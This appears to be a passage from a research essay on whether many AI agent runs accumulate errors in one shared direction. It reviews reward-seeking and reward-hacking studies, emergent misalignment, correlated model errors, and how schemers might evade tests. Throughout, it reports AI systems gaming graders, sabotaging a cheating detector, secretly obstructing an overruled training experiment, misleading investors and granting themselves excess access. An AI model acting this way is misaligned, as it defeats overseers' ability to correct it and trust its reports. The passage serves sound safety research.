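Rare misbehaviour has high error-incoherence even when it always goes in the same direction. Suppose an agent adds an unwanted entry to the access list in 1% of runs and never removes a needed one. Its error-incoherence is 0.99 because the agent does nothing wrong in most runs, so the occasional addition counts as variation. After 10,000 runs, the list would have 100 unwanted entries, give or take 10.

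Kinne (2026) makes a related criticism in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, arguing that splitting errors into bias and variance cannot detect "epistemic drift", in which a model's outputs gradually move away from the truth in one direction while standard checks still pass. This goes too far where a right answer is known, since a consistent departure from it would count as bias. The criticism is fairer for open-ended work, where there is no agreed target. Kinne founded a company that offers a method of detecting such drift. Kinne is also partly concerned with how updates and further training change the model itself, which is separate from drift in the files it edits.

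### How many runs it takes

If a consistent push remains, error-incoherence gives a first estimate of when it will matter. Let I be the error-incoherence of a single run. Variance then makes up a share I of the error, and squared bias makes up the rest, 1 − I. Drift equals scatter at the crossover number, which is the variance divided by the squared bias:

crossover number = I / (1 − I)

| Error-incoherence | Runs until drift equals scatter |
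|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.9998 | about 5,000 |
| 0.999999 | about 1 million |

At an error-incoherence of 0.99, if errors are independent, total drift equals the typical total scatter after 99 runs. An agent that runs a thousand times a day completes that many in under two and a half hours. The agent in the earlier access-list table, whose drift reached 1,000 entries, has an even higher error-incoherence of 0.9998.

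Thirty attempts are too few to detect such a push on SWE-bench. If a test fails at all in 30 attempts, its measured failure rate is at least 1/30, so its measured error-incoherence can't exceed 29/30, or about 0.97, even if the true value is 0.99 or 0.9999. That ceiling corresponds to a crossover of 29 runs.

The formula assumes independent runs, squared error and the same push on every task. For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main results use Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of squared error, so the formula does not apply to them exactly. The researchers found similar patterns with squared error, which they also used for SWE-bench.

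The assumption that the push is the same on every task is a bigger problem. Hägele and colleagues calculate bias separately for each question and square it before adding, which removes its sign. Their bias therefore combines the common push with the task-specific bias. In the earlier example of unneeded lines of code (common push 0.01, task-specific bias 0.2, variation between attempts 1), error-incoherence would be about 0.96, which suggests a crossover after 25 runs. That is roughly how many attempts at one typical task it takes for the consistent error to match the variation. If every run did a different task, it would take 10,400 runs for the common push to match the variation between runs.

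A model with no variation can have effects that cancel. If it always leaves the code one line too long on half its tasks and one line too short on the other half, its error-incoherence is 0, but over many tasks the code stays about the right length. By contrast, the agent that adds an unwanted entry in 1% of runs has errors that are nearly all variation but still add up.

### The argument on LessWrong

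RobertM gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would have extremely high error-incoherence, and asked why that should reassure anyone that the model would not coherently pursue goals against their interests.

A co-author of the paper replied that this would be a much better position. If such a model pursued a goal it was not trained for, the goal would probably vary across instances and over time. The co-author made an exception for a model that developers had directly trained towards a harmful goal.

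They were arguing about goals, but the same numbers can be used to calculate how errors accumulate. The result depends on whether 1e-6 is the bias or the squared bias. If it is the bias, as RobertM wrote, its square is 1e-12 and the crossover comes after a billion runs. At a thousand runs a day, that would take about 2,700 years, so the author's optimism would be reasonable for any one company. If 1e-6 is the squared bias, the term in the paper's formula, the crossover comes after a thousand runs, which would take one day at the same rate. After a million runs, the drift would be 1,000 units and the scatter only about 32.

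The error-incoherence is 0.999999999 on the first reading and 0.999 on the second. These values would look the same on a chart, but the crossover comes a million times later on the first reading. A developer who wants to rule out drift needs an estimate of the push, including its sign, and the number of runs that will affect the same persistent state.

RobertM also objected that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well while people test them and pursue a hidden goal later. The author answered that a schemer's errors would be mostly bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true if its harmful actions appear in most attempts at a test question. But a schemer that acted on its goal in one run in a thousand, always in the same way, would have an error-incoherence of 0.999. If it acted only on inputs that the tests never included,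 its measured error would not reflect the goal.

David Johnston, another LessWrong user, read the paper more favourably. He argued that a very capable model with a wrong goal would know how to achieve it and so should usually fail consistently, which means highly varied failures count somewhat against such a goal. He thought the results could fairly be called "extremely weak evidence" that far stronger systems will fail through confusion more often than through scheming. Another commenter pointed out that varied behaviour can itself be skilful, since the best strategy in many games is partly random. Even if Johnston is right, his argument is only about consistent goals, and a model without one could still have consistent habits.

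Some of the dispute came from the word "incoherence", which suggests confused thinking or a lack of purpose. A co-author acknowledged this in the comments and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The co-author also distinguished this property from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one transcript are related. The authors later revised the blog post to say "error incoherence". The proposed name makes it clearer that the measurement covers only whether repeated attempts at the same question produce the same error. For the access list, one would also need to know whether errors on different tasks push in the same direction.

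Hägele and colleagues describe a kind of consistent error that their tests largely leave out. They divide bias into two parts, the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what developers intended. They believe the objective was not meaningfully wrong for their tasks, since developers do want correct answers and working code. Where the objective is wrong, they worry that the second part would come to dominate, because better training would reduce the variance and the first part towards zero. Their blog post therefore recommends relatively more concern about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. Every run of the model would share any habits learned that way, and more training on the same objective would make those habits more consistent.

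## Why separate runs might push the same way

The habits that all runs of a model share cause drift only if they change the access list in the same direction across most of the tasks the company assigns. This could happen if training rewards apparent success, if a narrow bad lesson spreads to other behaviour, or if many unrelated tasks share an obstacle.

### Copies of one system

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would probably resemble each other in how well aligned they are. The simplest reason is that if a developer runs many copies of one system and that system has a bad goal, every copy has it. He expected even separately trained systems to be similar, because developers reuse training methods, make new models by training old ones further, and use existing AI to help build the next generation.

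The strongest of these reasons is that separate runs use copies of the same model. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained one small model 60 times from the same starting point, on the same questions in the same order, and let it choose its own rewards. The resulting models ranged from one that claimed human-like feelings to one that announced full marks in its own answers. But each model's answers were largely consistent across questions. Zhong calls this a toy project, and models that set their own rewards probably diverge more than models in ordinary training. Still, the results suggest that a direction shared by all copies of one model may not carry over to its successor.

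Even exact copies can work against each other if their shared goal is *indexical*, meaning that it refers to the copy that has it. Every run could have the goal "my task should succeed," but "my task" would refer to a different task each time. One run might grant an account access to get its job done, and another, assigned to a security review, might remove that access the next day along with other access that people need. Hubinger allowed for indexical goals but expected the copies to cooperate anyway. Uncoordinated runs can't cooperate, so their effects will have a common direction only if something in the training or the tasks gives them one.

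### What training pays for

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score depends on what the grader can detect, so a model can raise it by doing better work or by making the work look better. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists misaligned actions that current models routinely take to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, training on the test set and downplaying problems.

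Models can learn such behaviour without being told to cheat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes training models on four games with built-in loopholes, which the models often learned to exploit. In one game, the score was only a stand-in for the real aim, and in another, the model evaluated its own work.

Developers can use an automatic monitor to detect and penalise cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can reinforce whatever cheating the monitor misses. The misbehaviour that survives would then all be hard to notice, even if the tricks were otherwise unrelated. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors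 could not detect.

Training can also spread a habit that the grader never scores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for this. Let s be a number that measures some trait of an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The new average of the trait is the old average of ωs. Because ω itself averages 1, this gives

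change in average trait = average of ωs − average of s = covariance of ω and s

The trait therefore becomes more common if answers that have it tend to gain probability, for whatever reason. This is one part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The other part is zero for any trait that can be determined from the output alone.

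A run's displacement is such a trait, since it can be calculated from the run's edits. Its average is the common push, m, so the same formula gives the change in m during training. Suppose that at first 1% of runs add an unwanted entry to the access list and 1% remove a needed one, so m is zero. The grader doesn't check the list, but runs that add access finish their jobs slightly more often, and training makes them 10% more likely. Runs that remove access become 10% less likely. The change in m is then 0.01 × 1.1 − 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.002. This is the push in the earlier access-list example, which produced about 1,000 surplus entries in 500,000 runs.

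Soubki and colleagues first tested the formula in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when correlated with good actions and less common when correlated with bad ones. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that each included a user's suggested answer. The share of correct suggestions varied between 10% and 90% across experiments, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The formula's estimates closely followed the measured change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model.

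The covariance is an average over the training tasks, but drift depends on the tasks the company assigns. If adding access helped in most training tasks but half of the company's work is security reviews, the push could be weaker than expected from training, or go in the opposite direction.

### Working for the grader

A model might learn a separate trick for each kind of task, or it might learn one general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the general strategy *reward-seeking* and measures it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

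To test whether a model is reward-seeking, researchers train two copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one behaviour and the developer or user prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, each doing what it learned the grader rewards, the model is to that extent reward-seeking. The documents must make the two authorities disagree, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users wanted the same thing. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority, and on short programming tasks the method identified the correct authority each time.

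They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts.

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Promise broken when they say it rewards honesty | Difference |
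|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern also appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

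The main weakness of the evidence about training over time is that it comes from one lineage of models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't make every model a reward-seeker. In the promise test, both sets of documents also made the early version break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

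One possible explanation for the difference is how varied the training was. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model. Suppose a model reasons about the reward in a share p of its attempts at a task and relies on task-specific skills in the rest. It succeeds at rate r₁ when it reasons about the reward and at rate r₀ when it doesn't. If training strengthens each attempt in proportion to its reward, then by the covariance formula p grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀). Reasoning about the reward therefore spreads slowly while it is rare. With the same gap in success rates, p grows about 25 times as fast at 50% as at 1%. By the time the habit is common, the task-specific skills may have improved enough to close the gap that favoured it.

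More varied training favours the rare habit of reasoning about reward because a model that reasons this way in one environment can come to do so more often and more skilfully in others. In the toy model, the habit becomes dominant with enough variety in the environments, provided it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills do. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more variety it needs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for such training pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

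*Physics of RL* describes its assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that improving at one kind doesn't help with the other. A commenter also pointed out that arithmetic transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training may therefore favour many kinds of general strategy, most of which could be harmless.

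A model that does seek reward may still not push the access list in one direction, because the direction depends on what each run expects the grader to reward. The late version of o3 broke its promise either 87% or 9% of the time, depending on what it had learned about the grader. If the expectation comes from training, for instance that graders reward finished jobs, every run shares it and it can contribute to the common push, whereas an expectation that comes from one task's instructions adds a bias specific to that task.

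The two can mix in the company's agent. When a job stalls, a run trying to finish it adds too much access. When the job is to tidy the list, a run trying to make the list impressively short removes too much. If stalled jobs produce 55 of every 100 unwanted edits and tidying produces 45, the list slowly lengthens. If the company then doubles the amount of tidying, the list shortens, even though the model hasn't changed.

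Some variables are less likely to change sign in this way. Graders seldom reward a model for making its work look worse than it is, so a reward-seeking agent would probably leave problems out of its status reports on both stalled jobs and tidying jobs. The number of known problems missing from the company's records could then rise steadily while the access list grew and shrank.

Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. Redwood Research describes today's score-driven misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", but finds that it increasingly resembles *fitness-seeking*, its term for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several of these motives are at least about as plausible as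 reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. Two models that score equally well in training could therefore leave different changes behind when they are used.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can also change its unrelated behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them to the user. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the examples explained that they needed insecure code for a class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code without being asked.

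Research on these models' internals suggests how one lesson could affect behavior on so many topics. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a direction in the space of those numbers can correspond to a property such as hostility. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) reports a direction for misalignment in one misaligned model. Removing that direction greatly reduced misaligned answers, even in models trained on different bad examples. If training strengthens such a direction, the direction can affect runs that have no subject matter in common.

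Anthropic found a similar spread of misbehaviour in a model that learned to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. When the model began to cheat regularly, other misbehaviour increased. It cooperated with malicious users in test scenarios, and when the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

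Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model more broadly misaligned. When the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models, the models learned to cheat consistently but became more broadly misaligned only in some cases. Other open models have learned to cheat on a more varied set of coding tasks, without reading any documents about cheating, and shown almost no other misbehaviour. They seem to have learned a set of tricks for familiar kinds of task. That would be more likely to produce separate biases in different kinds of task than a push in a common direction.

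Where a broad propensity does develop, its effect on any one variable is still open. A generic propensity to misbehave without a coherent goal, such as Anthropic found in one of its research models, makes unwanted actions more frequent, but frequency and direction are separate quantities. Let p be the share of runs that make an unwanted edit to the access list, and let a be the share of those edits that add an entry. Then

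m = pa − p(1 − a) = p(2a − 1)

If a is one half, m is zero however badly the model behaves. The variance of a single displacement is close to p when p is small, so the crossover number, where drift equals scatter, is about

1 / (p(2a − 1)²)

| Runs with an unwanted edit (p) | Share that are additions (a) | Crossover number |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | never |
| 2% | 55% | 5,000 |
| 4% | 55% | 2,500 |
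| 2% | 65% | about 560 |

Doubling the amount of misbehaviour halves the time until drift shows, while raising the share of additions from 55% to 65% cuts that time to a ninth. Studies of emergent misalignment measure how often a model misbehaves, which corresponds to p, but provide very little information about the share of additions, a.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, provide some evidence on whether separate runs push the same way. They ran the same model repeatedly through simulated workplace scenarios. In one scenario, an AI company is about to train a model in a way that would weaken its ability to report on its own internal states. The project lead has already overruled an objection from the agent running the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Claude Opus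 4.6 intervened in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7, always openly.

Gemini's methods varied. In one run it replaced the data that specified the change with zeros, so the training appeared to succeed but did nothing. In others it rewrote code or invented the expected measurements. All of these obstructed the same experiment, because the scenario gave the agent only one plan to object to. If runs shared an objection to one kind of experiment, a developer's research could drift away from that kind of experiment even if every run used a different method.

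The pattern was different in a fraud scenario, in which a founder closing a company wants to hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the investors a misleading notice and later removed the payment from a company record. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice but then found stronger evidence, passed information from the founder's files to a lawyer and warned investors not to rely on what it had told them, although the founder had told it to stop. The model and scenario were the same, but some runs reduced what the investors knew and another increased it.

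These transcripts show that runs of one model can push the same variable in opposite directions. They don't show how often this happens, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for striking failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found them. The scenarios were also simulated, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs of the training scenario that it might be in a test.

### Obstacles that tasks have in common

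Runs that share only the obstacles they face might still leave similar changes behind. The idea comes from an older argument about AI systems with long-term goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) called this *instrumental convergence*.

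Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most goals keeps more options open. For example, an agent might have to choose between a door that leads to one outcome and a door that leads to three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, the second door is the best choice with probability 3/4.

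Much of this argument does not apply to a single run that ends after a few hours. Such a run gains nothing from resources it could use only next month, and it has little reason to protect itself beyond the end of its task. Turner's theorem also concerns the optimal strategy for each goal, while a language model's behavior may be far from optimal. And a company's tasks are not a random sample of all possible goals.

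Runs with different aims can still push the same way because each benefits from removing obstacles to its task. One agent may need permission to read a database to finish a report, while another needs permission to restart a server to complete a repair. More access helps both, and a broad grant also keeps an agent from being blocked again by the next missing permission. Restoring the old permissions afterward takes extra work and doesn't make the result look any better, so the added access is likely to remain after the run ends.

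This could produce a common push even if the runs share no goal beyond finishing the assigned task. Suppose missing permissions block 5% of runs in every kind of job, and the agent responds by granting unneeded access in 4% of those cases. That adds one surplus entry per 500 runs, or m = 0.002. A wider range of jobs would not cancel this push, because the obstacle is the same in all of them.

Tests provide some evidence for a shared obstacle, because many different tasks have a hidden grader. Højmark and colleagues collect several cases from other reports. One of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for its task. In its intermediate submissions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. Versions of o3 opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The tasks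 differed, but in each case the model got more information than its operators meant it to have.

The best objection is that runs facing the same obstacle can get what they need in different ways. An agent without permission to read a database might add itself to the access list, borrow another account's password, copy the data from an old backup or ask a person for help. Only the first lengthens the access list. The runs' effects might be much more consistent on a broader variable, such as how much data agents can reach, than on the length of any one list.

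Some obstacles lead an agent to remove access rather than grant it. A security scan may fail while old accounts remain active, and an agent trying to make it pass may delete accounts that people still use. The overall direction then depends on how often agents meet each kind of obstacle, which depends on the company as much as on the model. Drift toward wider access can also slow, because an agent has no reason to grant access that an earlier run already granted.

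### The direction of known incidents

Real incidents are one possible place to look for a common direction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using METR's own tests, information from the companies and public documents. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust.

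Every rogue deployment increases the number of unauthorised agents. This common direction follows from METR's decision to investigate rogue deployments, which gave it no reason to count cases where an agent wrongly shut down a program or took away somebody's access.

Any collection of incidents is also likely to overstate the share that expand an agent's reach. An agent that gives itself broad access may set off a security investigation, while one that wrongly removes an employee's access may only prompt a call to the help desk. Suppose a model wrongly adds access 1,000 times and wrongly removes it 1,000 times, and investigators record one in ten of the additions but only one in a hundred of the removals. Their catalogue would contain 100 additions and 10 removals, so 91% of the recorded incidents would expand access even though the model made both errors equally often. The companies in METR's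 exercise could also have details removed from the report or withdraw without public notice.

To estimate the sign for the access list, someone would need a random sample of all edits to it, including those nobody complained about. They would have to judge whether each edit was unwanted, which way it changed the list, and whether it came from a tendency of the model or an honest mistake.

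## Errors that repeat across runs and across models

Until someone takes such a sample, the nearest measurements concern ordinary errors, such as wrong exam answers, poor forecasts and invented software packages. Several studies have found that models repeat their own mistakes and each other's. How these findings apply to the access list also depends on whether the repeated mistakes push some quantity up or down, and whether a study compared different models or runs of one model.

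### Different models, the same wrong answers

People who use several models often hope each will catch the others' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the study looked only at questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

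| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Rate if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

These rates do not measure the direction of errors. Two models that both name Sydney as the capital of Australia have made the same mistake, but that mistake does not raise or lower any quantity.

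Agreement between models can do harm even when it causes no drift. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a language model at random to rank real CVs, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if every employer had ranked applicants at random. The total number of interviews was the same in both cases, but with the models, the same people were rejected repeatedly.

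Agreement between models can also push errors in one direction when one model grades another. The grading model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models weaker than itself, and it also underrated stronger ones. A company that always used its best model as the judge would therefore record scores that were nearly all too high.

### How much agreement to expect

The comparison with 33% assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that researchers must decide how much agreement to expect before they can call it excessive, and that this decision can determine the result. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.

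Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of both. If their errors are independent within each difficulty level, the models are both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of easy questions and 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of hard ones, an average of 70%. Using only their overall accuracy of 60%, we would expect 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. The 18-point difference comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

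Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard data with a baseline that accounted for difficulty. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counted as a difficult one. On Helm, the excess agreement shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the question looks hard. They demonstrated the problem with 40 random forests, a simpler kind of prediction program, trained on the same income data. When they analysed the forests alone, the errors seemed unrelated, and the shared errors showed up only after they added other kinds of program. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Among the more varied models on the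 Hugging Face leaderboard, some agreement remained and seemed to depend on who had built the models, and Jo and colleagues concluded that this part was real.

The dispute over whether the question or the model's weights cause a repeated error matters more for comparing models than for judging whether errors accumulate. If every run chooses the same tempting wrong option, every run leaves the same mistake behind in either case.

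### A lean towards "yes"

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three models are now far behind the best. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so it was positive when the forecast was too high and negative when it was too low.

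Spiro's main result is that the errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.77. A correlation does not depend on the models' average errors, so this result does not show that the errors share a common direction. For example, subtracting 0.118 from every GPT-4o forecast would remove that model's average error without changing the correlation.

Part of the correlation is also automatic, because each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the same outcome. Suppose two models picked every forecast independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and half the questions resolved "yes". The outcomes would have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts a variance of 1/12, so the errors would have a correlation of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. The automatic part is smaller when forecasts follow the outcomes. The real forecasts did so to some extent, so the three models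 probably share some errors, but the measured correlation should be compared with the automatic part rather than with zero to judge how many.

The average errors show a shared direction, since all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 0.118, 0.071 and 0.140. Each average comes from one model answering 568 different questions, so it estimates that model's common push, m, in forecasting. Spiro also reports each model's average squared error, which together with the average error gives the scatter.

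| Model | Average error | Surplus of expected "yes" outcomes over 568 questions | Scatter | Questions until drift equals scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.118 | 67 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.071 | 40 | 9 | 31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.140 | 80 | 10 | 8 |

The last two columns assume that errors on different questions are independent, which is not quite true if, for example, several questions concern the same election. Still, the drift is four to eight times the scatter. No single subject accounts for the drift, since the average error across the three models was positive in all five categories that Spiro analysed, from 0.074 for geopolitics to 0.249 for technology.

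The direction of the error may still depend on the kind of question. A model that always answered 50% would overestimate "yes" by 0.15 on average if 35% of the events happened, and underestimate it by 0.15 if 65% did. The three models did better than constant guessing, but a milder tendency to answer near 50% could explain part of their error. Measuring average error doesn't require a baseline for independence, because it compares forecasts with outcomes rather than with other forecasts, but Jo and colleagues' warning about the choice of questions still applies.

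Three models erring in the same direction also don't provide three independent confirmations. Human forecasters' errors followed a similar pattern across the five categories before ChatGPT was released, and Spiro suggests that the models learned the bias from human writing. With only five categories, the similarity could be partly chance.

### One model, asked again

Spiro asked each model each question only once, so the results cannot separate a model's fixed response to a question from chance. Research on invented software packages comes closer to separating the two. Programs often rely on packages, which are ready-made code that a single command downloads from a public registry. Models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist.

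Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the responses contained at least one invented name. The models invented 2,282 different names, and 104 of these came up in responses from all five models. Those 104 accounted for 42% of all mentions of invented names.

Churilov asked each model each question once, so this result also compares different models. The 2024 experiment that Churilov replicated tested repetition within a model as well. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Some inventions were therefore a fixed response to a particular prompt, which is a task-specific bias, and others were chance. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture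 Robust Learning*, draw a similar distinction for repeated training, where fresh randomness can reduce some shared failures but not those that come from gaps in the shared data.

When models invent packages, the number of non-existent packages that a codebase refers to can only rise. The same is true of any count of mistakes, so this direction comes from the choice of variable. A better test would use a variable that can move both ways, such as the number of packages a program lists as dependencies. That number might not drift if models left out needed packages as often as they added invented ones.

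Models also give similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 such requests. They scored pairs of responses for similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. Among runs of the same model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

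*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores exaggerate how similar the responses are. Responses that expressed different ideas still scored about 0.7 if they answered the same request. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remained under this stricter comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Across twelve topics, asking for something less obvious cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%.

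The models' repeated use of the river metaphor is a displacement only if people would have used it less often. The metaphor is ancient, and human writers might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Language models often overstate how broadly research findings apply when they summarise them, and they do so more than people do. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. A summary that leaves out a study's limits, for instance that it covered only one group of patients, makes the finding sound broader than it was. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, about 55% of the models' summaries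 would. The bias appeared in many of the models and across many texts, as we would expect if their errors drifted in a common direction.

### Whether these habits reach shared records

A model's habit changes a shared record only if people or programs let it through. The clearest case of this is the vocabulary of biomedical papers. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) projected how often each word would appear in 2024 abstracts from its frequency in 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected. The paper estimated that authors had used language models on at least 10% of that year's abstracts. Almost all the words that surged in 2024 were style words that could suit any subject, whereas those that surged during the Covid pandemic, such as "lockdown", were mostly nouns for a new subject.

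Kobak and colleagues chose these words because their use had risen, but later data provided a check. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) found that almost all of 379 words that had become more common in 2024 abstracts were also unusually common in 2025.

They then used the words to estimate how many papers involved a model. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with a projected 33%. Suppose authors used a model on a share β of abstracts, and all of those abstracts contained the word. Then 0.50 = 0.33(1 − β) + β, so β is about 0.25. Some of those abstracts probably lacked the word, so 25% is a minimum. Using many words at once, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of full papers showed signs of model-assisted writing that month.

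Authors used models separately, for unrelated research, yet the changes in wording shifted a real shared record in a common direction. Because the papers involved many models and versions, they show a direction common to language models rather than one specific to the runs of a single model. The changes were also stylistic, and human authors had accepted them. Some authors now avoid the best-known marker words, so people can resist this kind of drift once they know what to look for.

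An invented package name can also spread by copying. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the non-existent package react-codeshift to a single upload of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents. People copied the files until 237 code repositories referred to the package. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could, and a few downloads a day suggested that agents were trying to install it. Because all 237 references descend from one upload, they are not evidence that separate runs would have made the same mistake.

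Spiro looked for a similar effect on human forecasts and did not find one. The test used 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Spiro checked whether the crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts by more than its general movement towards the true outcome would explain. The coefficient was 0.023, which is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). It would mean that the crowd rose by 0.23 percentage points when a model's forecast was 10 points above the crowd's.

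That result is weak evidence that the bias did not spread. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Its "after" reading was the first forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, only two months after the launch. The model forecasts came from later systems that nobody could have consulted at the time. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, with a squared error about half that of the best of the three models. And the site takes the median of their forecasts, which a few copied answers would barely move.

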